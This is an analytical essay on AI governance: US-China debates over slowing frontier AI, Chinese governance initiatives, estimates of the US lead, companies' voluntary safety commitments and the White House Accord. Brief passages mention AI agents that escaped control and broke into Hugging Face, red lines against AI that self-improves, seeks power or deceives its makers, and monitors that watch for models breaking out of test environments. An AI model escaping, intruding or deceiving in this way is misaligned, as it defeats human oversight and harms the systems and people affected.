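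Export controls make consent even harder to get. According to the September essay, American companies should slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and Washington should widen that lead by withholding chips. A Chinese official who read this would see an agreement to slow down together as an agreement to keep China in second place, and could refuse it even while taking the dangers of AI seriously.

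Bauschard thinks that trying to build an overwhelming lead could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Americans have discussed similar action against China. According to *Military strikes on China's data centers?* in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report that considered such strikes as a way to stop China from reaching human-level AI first. The newspaper has every reason to make the report sound reckless, and considering strikes is not the same as recommending them. But even discussing them gives Beijing a reason to doubt that American controls are only about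 safety.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Amodei accepts these drawbacks because he thinks a Chinese lead would be worse. Bauschard calls the argument for that belief "more asserted than demonstrated". He wants its defenders to name a specific capability, such as cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could neither detect nor repair. He also wants them to show that it works outside a benchmark, that China could deploy it at scale, and that the advantage would outlast the next model release.

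Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control when he writes about accidents, but treating the same systems as weapons under firm state control when he writes about China. This objection is weaker than Bauschard's demand for a specific capability, because Amodei presents loss of control and Chinese domination as alternatives.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to stress the Chinese threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the habit to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on American innovation, in areas such as facial recognition, would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Such claims may still be true.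 Bauschard himself says the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough military and economic strength to deter an attack.

### What China has proposed

The Chinese government rejected the idea of a club of democracies before Amodei proposed one. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips. The Initiative gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and using unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. These clauses rule out limiting membership to democracies and denying other countries chips. The Initiative also calls for safety testing based on risk levels and for human control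 of AI, but it sets no test, threshold or penalty.

In July 2025 the government followed with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 13 parts. China Daily's *Smarten up* lists its principles, which include respect for national sovereignty, safety and controllability, and open cooperation. The part on safety proposes testing for risks, sharing information about threats, and establishing emergency procedures. Western safety researchers want much the same things. But much of the plan concerns development, including computing infrastructure, data and the use of AI in industry.

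Premier Li Qiang launched the plan at a conference in Shanghai, where the government also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (China Daily, 2025). The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to found the organisation on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. Seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to Fudan University (2026). The United States has not joined.

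The most concrete promises so far are about development. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) records what Xi offered developing countries over five years: 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, AI centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Lin said China would work with others to align governance rules and technical standards, and still wanted global governance to be under the United Nations. He mentioned no rule for frontier developers. The organisation is therefore closer to a development club than to a safety agreement, and it competes with Amodei's coalition for countries that have not chosen a side.

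In his speech at the same conference, Xi warned about risk but did not ask for a slowdown. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* quotes him as wanting AI to be secure and controllable and also to gallop "with both speed and stability". *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that he repeated China's objection to the "overstretching" of national security.

In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collected statements to show that China is willing to negotiate. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, for example, told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations.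 Such statements are good evidence that Beijing would negotiate. But MIRI selected them to make that case, and they commit the government to little, so they are poor evidence of what it would agree to.

### Beijing's reply to the September essay

The American and Chinese governments were already quarrelling when Amodei's essay appeared. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. OhmyNews reports that China's commerce ministry denied the charge the next day and threatened countermeasures, but in the same reply offered constructive talks on AI on the basis of equality.

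The sharpest response to Amodei was a Global Times commentary of 13 September, which another state newspaper reposted as Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The title accuses America's "tech right" of bringing out a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. The commentator grants that rapid progress has created real dangers, including loss of control, and calls them a problem for all humanity, but objects that Amodei would first cut off China's chips to widen the gap and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions attached. The commentator argues that China supplies too much of the world's AI to be left out, and that "controlling the pace" without it would be meaningless. Alberto wrongly attributes the newspaper's "Cold War playbook" charge to Xi himself.

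China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, used milder words on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," in the English version in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese report of the briefing, he also called on all parties to work together on AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. The next day the ministry added that no single country or company could produce an effective solution.

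Observers disagree about whether this was a refusal to slow down. OhmyNews concludes that China objects to American companies setting the limit on the pace of AI development, not to having a limit. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the official response rejected a coordinated slowdown. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Guo's words on 14 September fit either reading, since he attacked the description of China as a threat and did not discuss the pace of development.

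### Countries without frontier developers

An agreement between the United States and China would still leave out most of the world. Ryan notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's June essay, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out. Many of these countries are more vulnerable than the ones that build the models. Their hospitals have little spare capacity for an epidemic, their power and water systems have weak defences against cyberattack, and their economies may depend on a few digital platforms.

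They also depend on decisions they have no part in. In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, published in the official Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) complains that on 12 June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. The controls temporarily stopped all foreign organisations and citizens, including those of America's allies, from using the models. The article is a polemic, but it cites a report in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* that African developers widely use DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi to build models for local languages. A standard that left out those Chinese models would do little to protect their users.

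Ryan proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Experts in arms control would help to design checks that can work between rivals who do not trust each other.
- A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The United Nations would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

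The General Assembly has probably missed his deadline already, since new frontier models appear every few months. Exposed states could contribute a lot to reporting standards, because they know how their hospitals and networks fail, but few of them have the staff to design tests for frontier models. The last step is the most demanding, because the United States and China would have to let an outside body block their own companies' products, and neither has offered to.

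Nicolas Miailhe suggests how countries with some money and expertise could gain influence before such a body exists. In The Korea Times, he proposes that these "middle powers" pool their research institutes and computing budgets in a joint programme, sometimes called a CERN for AI after the European physics laboratory. They could then evaluate models themselves and help check whether others keep an agreement. Unlike Ryan's plan, this doesn't need permission from either of the two leading countries, though the participants would need access to the models they wanted to evaluate.

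### Agreements among scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed more easily than their governments. Since 2023, some of these scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small conferences that end in joint statements. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua have also signed.

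| Meeting | Main measures in the statement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of models above a certain capability; a third of developers' AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
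| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on preparing for emergencies; proof of safety from developers; independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers; red lines that others can verify; research on systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement is the most relevant to Amodei's plan. Prominent Chinese scientists signed it, and its red line on self-improvement covers much the same danger as the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed more than two years later. The red line would leave open how fast a developer may go once a human has approved the work.

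The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 has a broader group of contributors but creates no obligations for companies or governments. It grew out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua. They agreed on priorities for research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems already in use. They also looked for work that even competitors gain from sharing, as rival aircraft makers do with safety information.

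None of these scientists can bind a government, but some have access to officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who helped organise the Singapore conference, also chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. The statements at least contain wording that negotiators could borrow.

### The case against waiting for everyone

A body that decides by consensus can adopt only what its most reluctant member will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. Suppose three governments are considering a waiting period before developers use a new model to improve its successors. One would accept 90 days, another 30 and the third none. If they decide by consensus, they will adopt no waiting period, although the first two could have agreed on 30 days between themselves. The Paris declaration of 2025 fits this pattern, with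 about 60 signatories and no safety standard.

This is a serious objection to Ryan's plan for the United Nations. It is a weaker objection to a dialogue like Bishop's, because nearly all frontier developers are in two countries. Those two could begin an agreement on pacing by themselves, although either could also block it.

Treaties also take time. Ryan recalls that governments spent about a decade working on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that they should start early on AI. Someone who shares Amodei's fear of a dangerous swarm within a year could agree and still want American rules in the meantime. The record of direct talks is not much more encouraging. The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and planned to start a new safety dialogue only in November 2026.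 Welch writes that their recent dealings have produced little except frustration, and that they have different priorities, politics and business models. He therefore expected little from the September summit, but thought talks could prepare for more serious coordination once the dangers became harder to ignore.

American companies could also write a draft standard now and open it to others later. A test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon works the same way on a Chinese model as on an American one, and Chinese developers could comment on the draft or adopt it without joining the coalition. But this works only if the technical standard is separate from the coalition's other conditions. The Chinese government would still have the same reasons to refuse if adopting the test also meant accepting the chip controls or a judgment about China's political system.

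Miailhe's example of the ozone layer shows how a weak agreement can lead to strong rules. The Vienna Convention of 1985 provided only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Weeks later, scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. The framework was useful because it was already in place when the evidence arrived. With AI, there may be less time between convincing evidence and serious harm, which is a reason to have some binding rules before the broad agreement is finished.

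### What each side concedes

The two camps disagree less than the September exchange suggests. Ryan welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation and describes coordination among democracies as a beginning. The Korea Times quotes Amodei as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and his plan allows for narrow agreements with Beijing early on. The Global Times commentator accepts that loss of control is a danger to everyone, and the commerce ministry offered to talk during a dispute about distillation.

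Amodei and the Global Times still disagree about chip controls. Amodei wants to keep them in place while the United States and China negotiate, whereas the Global Times treats them as proof that the offer to negotiate is insincere.

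## The case for keeping ahead without an agreement

Amodei and the critics who would include China from the start all eventually want an agreement with Beijing. President Trump sees little need for one. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters asked Trump whether AI companies should slow down. He said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He accepted that the government could put guardrails on AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he offered no specifics and thought winning would itself help with the risks. Later that month he told the United Nations, "We reject the globalist scheme to control AI," as Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports. Although he agreed to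 the incident-reporting hotline with China, he said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

David Sacks, who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has explained more of the reasoning.

### The argument for staying in front

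On this view, the leading country sets the terms for everyone else. When Trump signed the White House Accord, he said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place, IANS reports. The claim is more defensible when applied to who gets a new capability first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American networks before anyone fixed them. Trump was therefore partly right to say that winning helps with the risks.

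Restraint would give a rival time to catch up. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks told CBS News on 14 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Even if it did, an agreement that nobody can check could slow the United States more than China, because it would restrain only the countries that comply, and cheating is probably easier to hide in China.

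Sacks also thinks that companies can police themselves, and he answered Amodei's call for pacing with "go ahead". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports his argument that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can slow it by slowing themselves. He thinks that making their models somewhat less powerful but more reliable is good business, because they would face enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He suspects that companies that demand regulation first want protection from competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has also chosen to discipline AI through product liability, with strict rules that start on 9 December.

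Sacks's "go ahead" is hard to reconcile with what he told CBS a day later, unless he thinks two companies could slow down while the rest of the American industry kept the country ahead. The evidence that markets reward caution is also mixed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced the delay. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also quotes Amodei saying that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of its lead over competitors. Liability, which Amodei wants alongside regulation, has a further weakness, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and the worst disasters would cost far more.

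### Why China might not slow down either

If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay in second place. Chinese developers can also regard the most dangerous models as an American problem, since American companies build them first. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagines Xi responding to a request to slow down by telling Trump to fix his own AI if he is worried. This is a columnist's guess, but Sacks gave Amodei much the same answer.

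American progress can also frighten Beijing into going faster. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the company announced Mythos Preview, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers fear falling further behind because they lack chips. If the United States paused and these developers didn't, they would have their best chance to catch up.

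### How large the lead is

Trump puts the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", while Amodei puts it at six to twelve months. Sacks said in June that the lead was only six to nine months and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sacks's estimate supports the argument against slowing down better than Trump's does, because a country 18 months ahead could slow down for a few months and still lead.

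Evaluators' measurements are closer to Sacks's figure, and all are below the low end of Trump's range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found in May that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The British government's AI Security Institute earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The gap may since have begun to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months, because the United States has restricted Chinese companies' use of chips elsewhere in Asia and American developers have made distillation harder.

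To calculate a lag, evaluators score every model and look up when an American model first reached the newest Chinese model's score. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, released in June, scored about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the lag was six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, for a lag of four months.

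The choice of tests matters a great deal, as some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing public software projects (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
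| Attacking a browser's software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The mathematics and science tests are nearly useless for measuring the lead because all three models score near the maximum. PortBench is more informative. It shows a wide gap, and developers cannot have trained on its questions because CAISI keeps them private.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on cyber tasks, but it scored less than half of Mythos Preview's 57.2 on ExploitBench. American models had improved very quickly in those four months. According to WPXI, METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that pace, a seven-month lead represents about as much progress as a 14-month lead did a year ago.

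Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much rankings can differ. In July it beat the best public American models at front-end coding (the visible parts of websites and apps) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 browser-attack tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The institutes warn that their estimate of its overall cyber ability is unusually uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

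The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the date and the benchmark. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' general index in July but ninth by mid-September. By November the best Chinese model scored 47 on a revised version of that index, and the best American one scored 65. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on another benchmark, LiveBench. Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test are rising.

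All these comparisons use public models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The resulting lead of nine months seems the best single estimate at present, though the two added months are a judgment rather than a measurement.

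### Compute and deployment

The American lead appears longer when estimated from compute than when measured by benchmarks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk reports, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. It expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between compute and capability. It attributes the difference between 13 months and the measured lead to distillation, which it thinks shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months. The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin because it comes largely from experiments with a single DeepSeek model.

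A factor of 16 is four doublings. If each doubling contributes equally to the 13 months, each adds a little over three months. American developers that gave up half their compute would then lose about three months of their lead, which is much less than half of it.

A country gains little from a model that its companies and army don't use. Anthropic worries that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that such advantages would not bring China to the frontier during a slowdown, because electricity is of limited use without advanced chips. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

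### How much delay a lead can pay for

If the follower keeps its pace and copies nothing, each week the leader delays shortens the lead by a week. A six-week delay therefore removes about a sixth of a nine-month lead.

| Lead at the start | Share used by a six-week delay | Position after a three-month delay | Position after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23% | 3 months ahead | 6 months behind |
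| 9 months | 15% | 6 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| 12 months | 12% | 9 months ahead | Level |
| 18 months | 8% | 15 months ahead | 6 months ahead |

If Trump's upper estimate is right, the United States could take the extra year that Amodei wants and still be six months ahead. With a nine-month lead, it could not do so and stay ahead, at least on these assumptions. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow for a year's delay.

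The table overstates how much a pause would shorten the lead if the follower depends on the leader. Suppose Chinese developers would advance at half their present speed without new American models to learn from. A six-month American pause would then shorten the lead by three months instead of six. Chinese developers would not slow down at once, because they could still learn from the models already released. Catching up would also be easier for them than pulling ahead, because once they caught up they would have no leader to copy.

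The ChinaTalk article therefore distinguishes between slowing development and delaying release. If American companies kept developing but released each new model six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the true lead might not shrink at all. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its companies without an agreement with China. Someone who thinks Beijing will never sign anything could still favour slowing down.

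Stopping distillation would protect the lead in a similar way. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. However, the defences hide a model's reasoning but not its actions, so a competitor can still learn from the code the model writes and the steps it takes.

Theft of a model's weights could erase the lead overnight. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to protect its weights better. If a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead, a delay that actually shortened the lead by six weeks would break even in expected lead if it cut the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points. Open publication erodes a lead more slowly, by letting competitors use a method without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Chinese developers publish useful ideas too, but according to ChinaTalk, American innovations far outnumber theirs.

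### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the postponement delays dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research.

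If that estimate is roughly right, the delay shortened a nine-month lead by about 1%, not by a sixth. It also gained almost no time, so any safety benefit must come from better security and alignment work during the six weeks.

Waiting periods have a larger effect in the group's model. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If it kept to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the complete automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay that point by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds a delay of about four months before superintelligence, but it uses the same model,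 so it isn't independent confirmation. In both analyses, the proposed wait adds much less time than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

### Losing control from the front

The main reply to Trump and Sacks is that a lead over China does not protect the United States from its own models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. The leading country also has no earlier accident abroad to learn from. Sacks answers, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." This would be enough if no company gambled and if companies could tell in advance which models they can control, but OpenAI did not expect its agents to escape.

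A lead can still help with this danger, because it gives the leader time to stop and fix a problem. But it helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and Trump says he is not. Lifland thinks even the whole lead would not be enough. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research now, try hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if Beijing refused. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also thinks the United States has room to slow down, and doubts China would push the frontier much further on its own.

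Evidence could help settle several parts of this dispute. The new defences against distillation and the tighter rules on chips already provide a rough test of how much Chinese progress depends on American technology. If Chinese models' lag on private tests such as PortBench grows well beyond nine months during 2027, their progress depended heavily on American models and chips, and slowing down would do less harm than Sacks fears. If the lag stays the same, he has a stronger case. Evaluators inside American companies could compare unreleased models with the best Chinese ones to measure hidden progress, which is now a matter of guesswork. They could also report whether escapes and deception become rarer as models improve. That would support Sacks's trust in the companies, but if such incidents become more common, each month of lead would bring the United States closer to an accident of its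 own.

American officials could say in advance how large a lead would be enough for them to accept a slowdown, although no measurement can determine that figure. Until they do, nobody can infer from a growing lead when they would accept one.

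## Whether competing companies can agree on safety rules and keep them

American developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, and researchers have counted how many the companies kept. Those counts provide some evidence on whether Sacks is right to trust them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16. None of them was from China or the Gulf. The companies promised to test models before release with help from outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish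 their models' limitations, study harms to society, and build AI to help address problems such as cancer.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They broke each commitment into smaller criteria and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

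This method counts only what companies disclose, so a company that scores zero could still have excellent security. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their weights, so the weight-security figure is the least reliable guide to what they did. But secrecy also weakens a joint promise, because a company that cannot see whether its rivals are keeping their word has less reason to keep its own.

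Some companies from non-democratic countries signed the safety commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Zhipu AI of Beijing (now Z.ai) and two organisations from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four companies joined later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed, though DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that made a separate domestic safety pledge in December 2024.

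Each of the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the closest that so many developers have come to promising to follow a common rule for stopping.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 companies as having published a framework. G42 is one of them, but the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories are not. So one of the five signatories from non-democratic jurisdictions kept its promise to publish, compared with 11 of the other 15. Five companies are too few to show that political systems explain the difference, especially as IBM, Samsung and Mistral are also missing from METR's list.

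Publishing a framework is also easier than fulfilling the rest of the promise. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and named no capability at which the company would pause, although such thresholds were central to the Seoul promise.

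Some companies also made their promises depend on their rivals' behaviour. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Such a clause is a reasonable protection against being the only careful company, but if every developer has one, a single careless release could loosen the rules for all of them.

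The people who apply a safety framework matter as much as its text. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also asked Google DeepMind to establish who has authority over safety decisions. Outsiders therefore could not be sure that a failed test would stop a release at either company.

The Seoul promise had one lasting effect, which was that legislators in California and Europe turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now covers both sets of rules. California's law also forbids a large developer to make materially false statements about how it follows its own framework. A company can still write a weak framework, but it now takes a legal risk if it ignores what it wrote.

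### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine lists six executives as signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

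It commits each company to four layers of control. The first is internal controls, such as software that watches for attempts by a model to break out of its test environment. These controls also cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. The third is an external auditor or evaluator that makes its own check. The fourth is a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and ensures that management acts on them.

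Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir all attended without signing, the Hindustan Times reports. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all made the 2023 commitments, so some companies that made the earlier promise have not joined the newer one.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* gives a longer list of omissions. The accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervision. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord does not define the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, or require anyone to publish the results. Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

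Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, but the accord sets no standard for what they should achieve. A developer could therefore pass every layer with controls designed to do very little. The accord also has no capability threshold or limit on the pace of development, so it would not by itself produce the slowdown that Amodei wants.

The accord might still have some legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promise. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, such as advertising an independent audit that the company never commissioned. It would have much more difficulty pursuing a company that commissioned a weak audit, because the accord does not define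 a good one. It also could not use this power to hold a developer that did not sign to the accord, because that developer made no promise.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Most of the agreement's content therefore depends on standards or laws written later.

### A standards body run by the companies

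Three of the signatories want a permanent organisation to write the standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American body to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would follow the example of FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers.

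The companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator but dropped the effort after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it, and then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from people who spoke to the American news site The Information, whose report 李 summarises in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They describe four planned tasks for SAFA:

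- support for outside testing before a model's release
- rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- practical definitions of what the companies' earlier promises require
- accreditation of independent auditors

The third task would address the weakness Stelling and colleagues found, if SAFA replaced 12 different ideas of intolerable risk with one. The fourth would fill a gap in the accord. But the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already tests models for the government. SAFA's enforcement powers were also undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Hassabis expects most of SAFA's money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of compute.

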